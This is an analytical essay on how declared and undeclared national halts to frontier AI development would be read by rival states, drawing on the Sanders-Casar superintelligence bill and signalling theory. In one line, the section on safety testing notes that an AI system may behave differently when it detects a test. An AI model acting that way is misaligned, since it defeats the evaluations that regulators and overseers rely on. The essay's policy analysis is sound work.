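# Declared and undeclared halts to frontier AI as signals to rival states

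## Two ways to halt frontier AI, and what a rival state can see of each

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. A small number of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, do most of that work. By late 2026, legislators, researchers and some of the companies' own executives were proposing to slow or stop it. A state can stop it with a declared halt, which it announces, typically in a statute. It can also use an undeclared halt, in which it sets safety requirements that no developer can currently meet, or withholds approvals that developers need, and never describes the result as a stop.

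Declared and undeclared halts might have much the same effect at home, since either way the companies aren't training larger models, but their effects abroad might differ. A government that stops its own developers usually wants rival governments to stop theirs in return (a reciprocal pause), and it worries that they will use the time to catch up. This raises the questions of whether declaring a halt makes a reciprocal pause easier to negotiate and verify, and whether a rival responds to the announcement by racing ahead.

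People disagree because a rival that knows what a published halt consists of can either match it or exploit it. But much depends on how the halt is drafted. The fullest example of a declared halt so far is a bill whose clauses differ a lot in how much a foreign government could learn from them.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 as S. 5493 on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The bill would temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence.

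According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one whose training used at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. The total number of these operations is the model's training compute. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually for a narrower purpose), and companies could not deploy covered systems that they had not yet released. The compute threshold makes this a bright-line rule, meaning that measurement can establish a breach, although measuring another country's training compute is harder than setting the threshold. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year.

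The conditions for ending the pause are much less precise. It would last until the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules, and neither condition has a deadline. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by rushing the appointments and issuing minimal rules. If the Senate disliked the department, it could leave posts empty, and the pause might then last for years even though no one had chosen that length. A foreign ministry reading these clauses would learn that the United States had stopped, but very little about how long the stop would last.

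A rival state would also find nothing in the pause to bargain over. A conditional halt is one whose law or announcement specifies what conduct by other states will extend or end it, but both reported conditions for ending the American pause are domestic. It would end when the American department was ready, whether or not China had stopped anything. The bill does address other countries, but on superintelligence rather than the pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their plan, lists international agreements, coordination with allies and policies such as export controls as ways to keep anyone in the world from building superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the new department would have to work with the State Department on such agreements. There is some tension between export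 controls and these agreements, since the country the controls target may well be the one whose signature is needed.

Applying the permanent ban requires judgement, and the sponsors' description of its target changed within weeks. Their first summary covered systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The release that accompanied the bill, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Some existing models arguably fit the earlier wording already, but the later wording is much harder to meet. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, which nobody can establish by counting operations.

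Another clause covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill's text bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors have said that current models can automate research. Reason, which opposes the bill, concludes that the ban would outlaw systems the leading laboratories already run. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but this is compatible with Reason's reading, since most AI systems are nowhere near the frontier. If that reading is right, the precursor clause would still hold back the frontier after the pause had formally ended. A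 foreign analyst could therefore expect either a ban on something that does not exist yet, going by the bill's title, or something close to a lasting stop, going by the precursor clause.

A person who recklessly violates some of the bill's clauses would risk a fine and up to 20 years in prison, and The Standard also reports ten-year bans from the AI industry for others. Companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Such penalties give a rival government some evidence that companies would comply, and so that the halt is real, provided it believes that American prosecutors would bring the cases.

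Neither bill has become law. The House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the available reports don't show either leaving committee. When the Senate bill was introduced, the Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), considered it unlikely to pass a Congress that Republicans controlled. On November 3 Democrats won both chambers, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. That helps the idea more than the bills themselves, which will lapse if they haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and President Trump, who opposes sweeping federal oversight of AI, could still veto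 them. In an interview released on November 11, Casar suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI systems that design and build better AI systems). He thought it might attract some Republicans.

### How a safety requirement becomes a halt

An undeclared halt does not require a clause that forbids development. The most likely route is an affirmative safety requirement, a rule that a developer must show its system is safe enough before it may proceed. Under drug regulation, for example, a manufacturer may not sell a new medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe and effective. If the evidence is inconclusive, the medicine stays off the market.

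In rough outline, a statute or an agency would decide which frontier AI systems need permission, perhaps by training compute. Before training, the developer would file a plan describing what it intends to build and what could go wrong. It would then argue, from tests on earlier models and its existing safeguards, that the risk of catastrophe stays below the level the regulator accepts. If the argument convinces the regulator's staff, training could start, and the developer would go through a similar review before release. If not, the developer could revise its filing and try again as often as it likes, but it could not train until the staff were convinced.

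Where a government must show that a system is dangerous before it can intervene, a developer can proceed while the risk is unknown. Under an affirmative requirement, the developer must first show that the system is safe, so the same uncertainty prevents it from proceeding. If no developer can show this, the whole industry stops through a series of refusals to individual companies, without any official ordering an industry-wide halt.

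*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes similar past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Under those promises, each company judged for itself whether that condition was met, which is the main thing an affirmative requirement would change.

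The showing may be impossible for any developer to make. Suppose the regulator wanted 95% confidence that a system fails catastrophically in fewer than one use in a million, and the developer relied on testing alone. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The developer would therefore need roughly three million trials without a single failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is difficult to achieve with a system that may behave differently when it detects a test. A system that doesn't exist yet can't be tested, so any showing before training is a forecast. A regulator could accept a looser figure or other kinds of evidence, and the strictness of the requirement depends almost entirely on such choices.

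Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think the difficulty is more basic. They argue that scientists and regulators do not know how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose in future, so regulating models case by case is bound to fail. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports their fear that companies would carry on dangerously with official approval. That assumes the regulator approves models it cannot assess. If it refused them instead, it would halt frontier AI completely. The rule could be worded identically in both cases, so a foreign government with only the wording to go on could not tell them apart.

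The proposal that Westover and Sheffield were criticising also shows that an undeclared halt needn't involve deceit. On November 30 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined possible legislation that included mandatory risk assessments before training, a government power to block models deemed unsafe, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models. He also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet if Congress enacted such thresholds and no company could meet them, American frontier development would stop, and the legislators who voted for them might not have expected it. A rival would then have to work out whether Washington was concealing a deliberate halt or had caused one by accident.

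The proposed Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, contains a different instrument, a power to suspend development. Under such a power, development continues until an official orders it to stop, rather than waiting for approval to start as it would under an affirmative requirement. Each suspension therefore begins with an order on a specific day. To halt the whole frontier, officials would have to suspend every leading developer at about the same time, which would be hard to pass off as routine supervision. They might still keep the orders, or the reasons for them, confidential.

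With an affirmative requirement, there is no such act to look for. The standard may be on a government website where a foreign analyst can read it, but its effect is harder to see. If no American company has released a stronger model for nine months, every application may have failed, or nobody may have applied. One company may be three weeks from approval, or companies may be using stronger models internally under a rule that covers only release. The analyst could not tell these situations apart by reading the standard.

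The end of an undeclared halt is even harder to observe. A statutory halt ends when legislators repeal it or its stated conditions are met, and both usually leave a public trace. An undeclared halt can end when the regulator approves one company's file, which may be confidential, and training could begin the same day. A rival that had slowed its own work to match might not find out until the finished model appeared. The halting government also could not honestly promise that the halt would last, because its length would depend on how soon one of its own companies convinced the regulator with a good enough argument.

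### What "open" and "opaque" run together

The labels "open" and "opaque" each combine three facts about a halt: whether the state declares it as a halt, whether a legislature or an agency imposes it, and whether its test is a fixed threshold or a judgement. Real proposals mix these features. In the clearest open case, a legislature openly bans training above some number of operations. In the clearest opaque case, an agency quietly applies a standard of acceptable risk and never mentions a halt.

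| Measure | Avowed as a halt? | Who imposes it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in the Sanders-Casar bill | Yes | Legislature, with an agency's progress ending it | Bright line: 10^25 operations |
| Superintelligence ban in the same bill | Yes | Legislature | Judgement of capability |
| Approval regime after the pause | No | Agency, under a statute | Depends on rules not yet written |
| Data-centre moratorium bill, March 2026 | Yes | Legislature | Mostly a bright line: construction of new data centres |
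| British private member's bill on superintelligence | Yes | Legislature | Judgement of capability |
| US pause on gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Yes | Executive branch | Judgement of what an experiment might produce |

The data-centre bill comes closest to being open in every respect. Sanders introduced it on March 25, 2026, and it would impose a moratorium on building new data centres until Congress enacts legislation that safeguards the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). No agency could end the moratorium by completing an administrative process. The moratorium would apply to new buildings, though, so companies could keep training models in the data centres they already had.

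The British bill is just as openly a ban, but its test is far vaguer. The law firm Pinsent Masons says it would curb systems that could seriously damage national security because they can neutralise or circumvent human authorities. A foreign government could read the whole bill and still not know whether it covered a given model. The bill would create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban, but it is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law. A government can also declare a halt without legislation. In 2014 the US executive branch openly paused new federal funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which can make viruses more transmissible or more virulent.

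The table omits an undeclared halt that rests on a bright line. For example, an agency could require that a model resist every attack in a fixed, published set before its developer may train a successor. Anyone with access to the model could check the result, and if no model ever passed, frontier development would stop without an announcement. Most draft safety law is very different. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms that the draft defines. A rule built on such a phrase is an evaluative standard, which takes expert judgement to apply. Two governments could adopt the same phrase in good faith and apply it with very different severity.

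These features probably matter at different points in a negotiation. To trade its halt for a rival's, a government has to tell the rival that it has one, although it could do so confidentially while denying it at home. For inspectors, the test matters more than whether the government acknowledges the halt, and an unacknowledged cap on training compute would serve them better than a publicly announced ban on "superintelligence". Whether a legislature or an agency imposed the halt mainly affects how quickly it could end, since an agency can often change its rules faster than a legislature can repeal a law.

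The Sanders-Casar bill could produce a declared halt followed by an undeclared one, because its declared pause gives way to an approval regime. The bill as introduced leaves the strictness of that regime to a department that does not yet exist. Once the department had written its rules, companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide reports that they would also need authorization to develop qualifying models. If the rules required a showing that no company could make, development would stay stopped after the pause had officially ended. A rival that took the official end at face value would conclude that the Americans had restarted and might restart too, so a reciprocal pause could collapse while both sides were still observing it in practice. If the rules were lenient, development could resume once the declared pause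 ended.

### Why the evidence has to be indirect

No state has halted its whole frontier AI industry in either way, so nobody has seen how a rival would respond. A single case would settle little, because a government would choose the form of its halt partly by guessing how its rivals would react. An observer would then find it hard to separate the effect of that form from the effect of the circumstances that led the government to choose it.

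Undeclared halts are hard to count because a state that never called its measure a halt leaves no statute with the word in it, and historians find such cases mostly when somebody complained or the archives opened. Halts that foreign governments never noticed are the least likely to be on record. How a rival read a halt is usually secret too, recorded in intelligence assessments that stay closed for decades. The available evidence is therefore indirect. It consists of formal theories of signalling and of races, experiments in which people make and break promises for small sums, halts in nuclear, biological and other technologies, technical work on monitoring, and statements about pauses from governments and companies that have not yet had to keep one. Frontier AI differs from each of the earlier technologies in ways that could change how a rival reads a halt, above all in how quickly a developer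 could resume and how little of that an outsider might see.

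## What signalling theory says about declared and undeclared halts

A government that stops its developers and wants a rival to stop too has to persuade the rival that the work has ended and won't soon resume. Saying so achieves little, because a government that planned to carry on in secret would say the same. Political scientists call such statements cheap talk because the speaker gives up nothing by making them, whether they are true or false.

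Cheap talk can work between people who want the same outcome. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can agree on who will reverse, and neither gains by lying. With a halt to frontier AI, a government that intends to cheat gains the most from a rival's trust, because it could train larger models while the rival halted. The rival knows this, so it discounts the government's statements about halting.

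A costly signal is an act that informs others about a state's intentions because a state with different intentions would lose too much by doing it. Yoder explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) that what matters is how much a dishonest state would lose by sending the signal. Ideally, an honest state would lose nothing by sending it, while a dishonest one would suffer ruinous losses.

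### Four ways to pay for a signal

Most later work starts from a distinction that the political scientist James Fearon drew in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A leader can tie hands by ensuring that they will suffer if they later break a commitment, usually through audience costs, the political damage at home or abroad from breaking a public commitment. A leader can instead sink costs by spending resources up front that they can't recover whatever they decide later, as when a government mobilises troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. On average they do better by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war.

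Real acts tend to combine sunk costs with tied hands. Mobilisation costs money whatever happens next, but it also improves the odds of winning a war, which makes backing down less attractive. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) models both effects together and finds that bluffing becomes possible. A halt to frontier AI also combines the two, so a rival can't assume that only sincere governments would announce one.

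*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts a signal's costs by whether the state bears them now or later and whether the amount depends on the state keeping its word. Combining these two distinctions gives four mechanisms, and declared and undeclared halts each involve several of them.

| Mechanism | When the state pays | In a declared halt | In an undeclared halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Political price of restarting after a public promise | Close to nothing, since there is no promise to break |
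| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Abandoned training runs, a new enforcement body | Abandoned training runs, a new licensing office |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Revenue and technical lead lost each month | The same monthly losses |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it recovers some or all if it keeps its word | Assets deposited with a third party against the promise | Possible only under a confidential agreement |

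The monthly losses are probably the largest cost of a halt, and they are the same whether or not the state declares it. If so, declaring a halt adds little to the total cost. But the monthly losses are weakened as a signal because the state can end them by restarting. Quek separates installment costs that a sender cannot escape, such as the upkeep of a base that would be even more expensive to dismantle, from those it might stop paying. Observers discount the escapable kind, and the sender may need to tie its hands to make them believable. In the third month of an undeclared halt, a rival can estimate the losses so far, but nothing commits the government to continuing for a fourth.

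Quek also tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited online in 2017. They read about a fictional country that threatened war over territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat. The threat came with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10. Tied hands and installment costs gave a similar pattern, in which a signal with a cost of 2 did no better than one with no cost. Only reducible costs improved credibility at every step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

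These respondents were judging threats, and they weren't officials, so the numbers don't apply directly to a pause. But they do suggest that a government announcing a halt with a high threshold and generous exemptions may get no more credit than one that makes a speech. It might do better by adding a modest deposit that it loses if it cheats.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same four mechanisms to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. The brief classes licensing and registration requirements as sunk costs because the state incurs the cost from the start. Unilateral policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test models count as tying hands. Sustained verification and accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres are installment costs, and investment in more interpretable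 models is a reducible cost.

On this scheme an undeclared halt mainly sinks costs, while a declared one also ties hands. But an undeclared halt is an imperfect example of a sunk-cost signal. A licensing office costs about the same to run whether it approves every application or none, so a rival that sees the office learns only that the state was willing to pay for licensing, which is far cheaper than a halt. Most of the cost of a halt comes from the refusals, and those may be confidential. The state also may not have intended to send a message. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that not all signals are intentional, and a licensing rule that stops an industry by accident is a plausible example.

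### How much a halt should change a rival's mind

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how the form of a halt could matter. The numbers here are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a rival starts out thinking it 50% likely that the other state means to stay stopped. It believes that sincere states declare a halt 60% of the time and insincere states 20% of the time. When it sees a declared halt, its new belief is

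P(sincere | declared halt) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%.

Now suppose the only halts on offer are undeclared, and that they arise in 50% of cases with sincere states and 40% with insincere ones. The same sum gives 0.25 / 0.45, or about 56%. (The two pairs of figures describe separate situations. Read as alternatives open to one sincere state, 60% and 50% would add up to more than 100%.)

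How much a halt should change a rival's belief that the halting state is sincere depends only on how much more likely sincere states are to halt than insincere ones. Sincere states are three times as likely as insincere ones to declare a halt, but only 1.25 times as likely to have an undeclared one. A rival that initially put the chance of sincerity at 10% would therefore raise it to 25% after a declared halt and 12% after an undeclared one. A defence ministry would not stop its own programme at either level of belief.

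The gap between 75% and 56% therefore rests on two assumptions. The first is that insincere governments would lose a lot by declaring a halt. If they would lose so little that 48% of them declared one, the ratio would fall to 1.25 and the advantage of declaring would disappear. The second is that undeclared halts often happen for reasons unrelated to a state's intentions towards its rival, which is why the insincere figure is as high as 40%. A rival with a good source inside the licensing agency might be able to identify these accidental halts and disregard them. If that cut the 40% to about 17%, an undeclared halt would be as persuasive as a declared one.

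Silence can also count as evidence when a state could have declared a halt and didn't. On the figures above, 40% of sincere states and 80% of insincere ones stay silent, so silence lowers the rival's belief that the state is sincere from 50% to 33%. This should worry a government that hopes to earn trust through an undeclared halt, because a rival that expects sincere governments to declare will trust it less even before checking what its developers are doing.

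### Why it is harder to reassure than to threaten

Most signalling theory was developed to study threats, but a halt is an attempt to reassure a rival that the halting state does not intend to exploit it. Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder than making threats, though not impossible, and identifies three barriers that threats mostly avoid.

When a weak state is growing stronger, its cooperation reveals little about what it will do once it is strong. It has good reason to cooperate whatever its aims, because hostile behaviour would provoke stronger states into holding it back. Yoder describes how American observers faced this problem with China in the early 2000s. China was cooperating with US-led institutions, but a China with hostile aims would have done the same, because cooperation kept its economy growing and avoided containment.

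The same reasoning makes a halt by the state that is behind in AI a weak signal. That state would welcome almost any arrangement that stopped the leader, so a rival can learn little about its longer-term aims from its agreement. A halt by the leader is more informative, since the leader had less need to please anyone. Still, the leader might gain a great deal of power when it restarts, and the rival wants to know how it would behave then.

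Another difficulty is that restraint has drawbacks even for honest states. A government that truly intends to fight loses nothing by publicly vowing to, because it never expects to break the vow. For an equivalent vow of restraint to work, somebody has to punish the leader who breaks it. Voters who distrust the rival are unlikely to do that, and the experiments Yoder cites find that audience costs are weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent. Allies might punish a broken promise, but only if they disliked the change of course and could credibly turn to other partners. An American ally that also feared China might well welcome the reopening of American laboratories.

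Restraint also weakens a state against every other country, not just the one it is signalling to. The United States could not halt its frontier developers in relation to China alone, and a third country that carried on would gain on both. Yoder adds that an arms control agreement is a credible signal only if its terms favour the other side, since a state with hostile aims would willingly sign one that favoured itself. The halts that would most reassure a rival are therefore the ones that would weaken an honest government most. Honest governments then offer something weaker, such as a short halt with exemptions, which a dishonest government can copy without giving up much.

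The remaining barrier matters most for the choice between declared and undeclared halts. A rival often can't tell which issue motivates a state's act, and so can't tell what the act implies about the issues the rival cares about. Yoder compares this to an equation with two unknowns, because the rival can't work out from the state's behaviour whether their aims on a vital issue are compatible unless it also knows how much weight the state gives that issue.

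His main example is the South China Sea. China may want the disputed waters for their natural resources, military power in the region, or control of maritime trade, or because they matter to its national identity. Chinese assertiveness there means little for the United States if the motive is resources or identity, but a great deal if it is control of trade routes. A Chinese government that wanted to control the trade routes would have good reason to claim that its motive was identity. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany similarly presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans.

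States that are bargaining openly have the opposite incentive. They gain by revealing what they care about most, because that is where they want concessions. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

If no frontier model has won approval under a licensing rule for nine months, there are several possible explanations. The government may want to lower the risk of a race and hope its rival will notice. Officials may be worried about faulty products, with no thought of foreign governments. Or the agency might have too few staff to read the applications. The companies would be equally idle in all three cases, but each explanation implies a different future.

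A halt meant as restraint towards a rival would have to cover military and classified work, and would probably last as long as the rival held back too. A halt meant to protect consumers could exempt that work, because nobody sells classified models to the public, and it would end when companies satisfied the testers. A halt caused by a backlog would end when the agency hired more people. A rival that mistook a backlog for restraint might stop its own programme in return for a halt that was about to end anyway.

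The government can try to explain this, but its incentives make the explanation less credible. A government with hostile aims and a slow agency would privately describe the backlog as a deliberate pause and claim credit for it. After the first approval, it could say that an independent regulator had acted on domestic grounds. Both statements are easy to make, and an honest government in the same position might well make both.

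A declared halt narrows the possible explanations, but a clause stating its purpose is not enough to settle the matter, since legislators can write whatever purpose they like. The scope of the law is better evidence. It is hard to explain a halt as consumer protection if it also binds defence contractors and national laboratories, or if it lasts as long as another named country holds back. A data-centre moratorium passed to protect the public would leave a foreign reader with much of the ambiguity of an undeclared halt.

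One partial remedy Yoder sees is for the receiving state to take limited precautions whatever the other side does. A hostile state then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes more informative. In AI, the receiving state could pause its largest training runs but keep its research staff together and its data centres ready. The halting government might resent these precautions, but they could make its signal easier to believe.

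### When the price is the lead itself

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply signalling theory directly to AI. They consider a United States that is about to acquire AI that would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get what it wanted across every kind of power and keep that position indefinitely. Other countries might attack first to prevent this. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince them that it would not use such power to threaten their survival. They explicitly exclude the option of not developing the technology, so applying their analysis to halts requires extrapolation.

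Patell and Guest identify two problems. The power-shift problem is that penalties which look large today may look small once AI has made a country more powerful. A country whose economy AI had transformed might easily absorb a financial loss that would cripple it now, and a dominant country might not care what others thought of its broken promises. The type-shift problem is that intentions change. Leaders leave office, and those who stay may become more ambitious as their power grows. A rival might therefore believe everything the current government says about itself and still distrust a future one.

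They conclude that sunk costs are poorly suited to showing restraint. In their basic model, a state that is either restrained or aggressive sends a signal at cost m. Its rival then decides whether to start a preventive conflict, which would cost each side c. If the rival holds back, the state becomes dominant and chooses whether to exploit its position. An aggressive state gains V from exploiting it, and a restrained state gains nothing.

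Suppose the rival will attack unless it sees the signal, and the signal is a sunk cost. A restrained state will pay up to c to avoid the conflict. An aggressive state will pay up to V + c, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate. The aggressive state will therefore pay any price the restrained state would, so the rival learns nothing from seeing it paid. After paying, the aggressive state still prefers V to nothing, so it exploits its advantage.

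A state that ties its hands pays m only if it breaks its promise. If m is at least as large as V, even an aggressive state keeps its word, so the rival doesn't need to know which type it faces. Here the commitment works by changing what the state will later want to do, and it reveals nothing about the state's type. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which earlier work had often confused. The practical problem for Patell and Guest is that V may be far larger than any ordinary audience cost.

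The argument against using sunk costs as signals assumes that an aggressive state still gets its prize after incurring them. That argument applies less clearly to a halt, because part of what the state gives up is the prize itself: every month of standing still can reduce its lead.

Suppose a halt brings a government a benefit b, from lower tension and perhaps a matching pause, and costs it e in lost revenue. A restrained government halts if b is greater than e. An aggressive one also loses kV, where V is the value it places on dominance and k is the amount by which the halt lowers its chance of achieving it, so it halts only if b is greater than e + kV. When b is between e and e + kV, only restrained governments halt, and the rival can tell the two types apart. A large V defeats the monetary signal but helps here, because a government that values dominance more loses more by giving up its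 lead.

This works only if k is well above zero, and a government has several ways to keep k small. It could make the halt short, use the time to stockpile chips and improve its training methods so that it restarts at a higher speed, or carry on in secret. k also shrinks if the rival agrees to stop. Suppose a leader is twelve months ahead of a rival advancing at a steady pace. If the leader halts alone for six months, its lead falls to six months. If the rival also halts from the first day, the lead is still twelve months when both restart. An aggressive leader could therefore welcome a reciprocal pause, because it gives up little and protects its position.

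So the criticism of sunk costs mostly applies to a pause that both sides join at once, but mostly not to a long halt by one side alone. The informative part of a halt is the period when the state has stopped and its rival hasn't. The signal is costly because the rival could use that period to race ahead, though whether it would is a separate question.

A conditional halt, such as a law that ended the American halt after ninety days unless China matched it, would limit the loss and reassure nervous legislators. But China would learn less about American intentions from it than from an unconditional halt. A state that halts without declaring it may give up months of its lead and get no credit, because its rival doesn't know about the halt. The state could later open its records to show what it gave up. The records would be strong evidence if they proved that it stopped deliberately, but a string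 of failed applications would look much the same.

A halt also partly eases the type-shift problem, which is Patell and Guest's concern that a government's aims will change as dominance comes within reach. While the halt lasts, dominance stays further away and is less tempting. But a new government can end the halt, and the rival still has to guess who will be in office when that happens.

One of their more speculative proposals fits a declared halt quite well. A state could place assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. They suggest housing a significant number of American AI chips in a jurisdiction where the United States has little control. Americans could still use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a violation. This would be a reducible cost, the mechanism that did best in Quek's experiment. For a halt, the chips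 could run existing models while the host checked that nobody was using them to train new ones. The difficulties are considerable, since the parties would have to agree on how many chips to deposit and when to return them, and a powerful state might take them back by force. A government that denied having a halt would also struggle to explain why its chips were abroad.

### The case for a quiet halt

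The arguments so far mostly favour openness, but research on secret diplomacy gives reasons for secrecy. Shuhei Kurizaki argues that private threats can work better than public ones because the other leader can give way without public humiliation. Keren Yarhi-Milo has made a related case for secret reassurance. A leader whose own public would punish any conciliation can still offer it privately, and the offer carries some risk because the rival could expose it and cause a scandal.

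Both arguments apply to AI. If Congress passed a halt and demanded that China match it, a Chinese leader who complied would appear to be obeying an American law. An American president who declared a halt first would be accused of giving away the country's lead. If both governments tightened their licensing rules without announcing it, neither would have to defend a concession, and each could describe the change as ordinary safety policy.

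Private talk can carry some information even when a state faces no direct penalty for what it says. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) shows that this can happen when states have several issues at stake. A government that says it cares about one issue more than another gives up some chance of winning concessions on the other, which makes the claim more believable. China might, for instance, privately rank relief from chip export controls above limits on American training runs. But this result comes from bargaining, where states want others to know their priorities. Yoder points out that a state trying to look harmless often has reason to disguise its priorities.

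Patell and Guest treat private assurances as cheap talk, but not as worthless. Consistent statements over years may shift a rival's expectations a little. Regular contact also lets a government find out whether the rival believes it before relying on that belief.

Much of the case for secrecy depends on whom the halt is hidden from. Kurizaki and Yarhi-Milo describe governments that hide something from the public but tell the rival. An undeclared halt may be hidden from both, which spares the leaders embarrassment but leaves the rival nothing to reciprocate. A government that wants the benefits of secrecy has to tell the rival privately and provide evidence, such as a list of refused applications or records of how the largest data centres are using their chips.

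A halt disclosed only to the rival is also difficult to keep secret. The companies whose applications fail would know, and so would their investors and thousands of employees. A democratic government might keep its reasons confidential, but the refusals would probably leak. This could help the signal, because a company that complains publicly about a refusal has lost money and usually has little reason to help its government mislead a foreign one. The complaint would be better evidence of a real stop than anything the government said privately, but it would also end the secrecy that made the arrangement comfortable.

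Secrecy also makes an undeclared halt easy to reverse. Citizens who never heard the promise can't punish their leaders for breaking it, so only the rival's reaction deters the government from restarting. The rival might hesitate to expose the breach, because doing so could reveal its own concession. That hesitation would weaken the penalty for cheating.

A government could combine the two approaches by legislating a halt openly for domestic reasons, without public demands, and negotiating the matching terms in private. The public promise would still make restarting politically harder at home, while the rival could respond without seeming to submit. The statute would appear unilateral because the conditions that made it reciprocal would be in a confidential agreement. However, legislators unaware of the agreement might breach it by changing the law.

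### What a statute adds, and how it ends

A public promise ties the hands of the president who makes it. Fearon doubted that leaders could bind themselves far into the future because, as Yoder quotes him, "leaders and circumstances change over time". A statute partly answers this objection because it stays in force when the government changes, and a successor who wants to end the halt has to change the law or find a way around it.

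In the United States, repeal requires a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Senate rules usually raise that chamber's threshold to sixty votes. Any one of these actors can block repeal, so a rival need not trust all of them. Repeal is also slow and public, which gives the rival some warning.

But a statutory halt can also end without repeal. Congress could attach an exemption to a large budget or defence bill that few members want to oppose, or refuse to fund enforcement. A president could stop prosecuting violations. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the secretary adjusts the compute threshold each year and could end the pause without a vote by raising it above the compute needed for any model companies planned to train, if that power allows so large an increase.

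Patell and Guest recount that the US executive branch has read the law limiting "hostilities" to sixty days narrowly, arguing that some operations, including the 2011 air strikes on Libya, were not hostilities. A president who wanted a military training run could similarly argue that the halt covered only commercial developers. Patell and Guest think that if Congress had stronger authority over the use of force, a president would face worse consequences for defying it. By analogy, a halt that named military and intelligence projects would leave a president less room to reinterpret it and would give members of Congress a clear breach to object to.

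An agency rule can be more durable than its reputation suggests, because an American agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review before it can withdraw a formal rule. If the rule sets an evaluative standard, however, the agency can end the halt without withdrawing the rule, by approving one company's application.

Courts are a further source of doubt. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, examine how American law could constrain a licensing system for AI models. They find that the First Amendment may protect some algorithms or outputs without ruling out regulation, and that policymakers also have to consider the licensing agency's authority and how courts would review its decisions. In an undeclared halt, a company refused a licence might argue that Congress never gave the agency power to stop a whole industry.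 If a judge agreed, the halt would end against the government's wishes. A statute that expressly ordered the halt would remove that argument, though constitutional objections would remain.

Governments may not want a commitment that is hard to escape. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that states avoided tying their hands during the Cold War because they feared being unable to stay out of the wrong war, contrary to the common view that they tied their hands to make their threats believable. A halt raises a similar fear, that a government will be unable to restart after discovering that its rival has cheated. If Reiter's argument extends to restraint, most declared halts will contain exit clauses, and sincere governments will want them as much as insincere ones. A foreign analyst should therefore read an exit clause as normal caution and look at what would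 trigger it.

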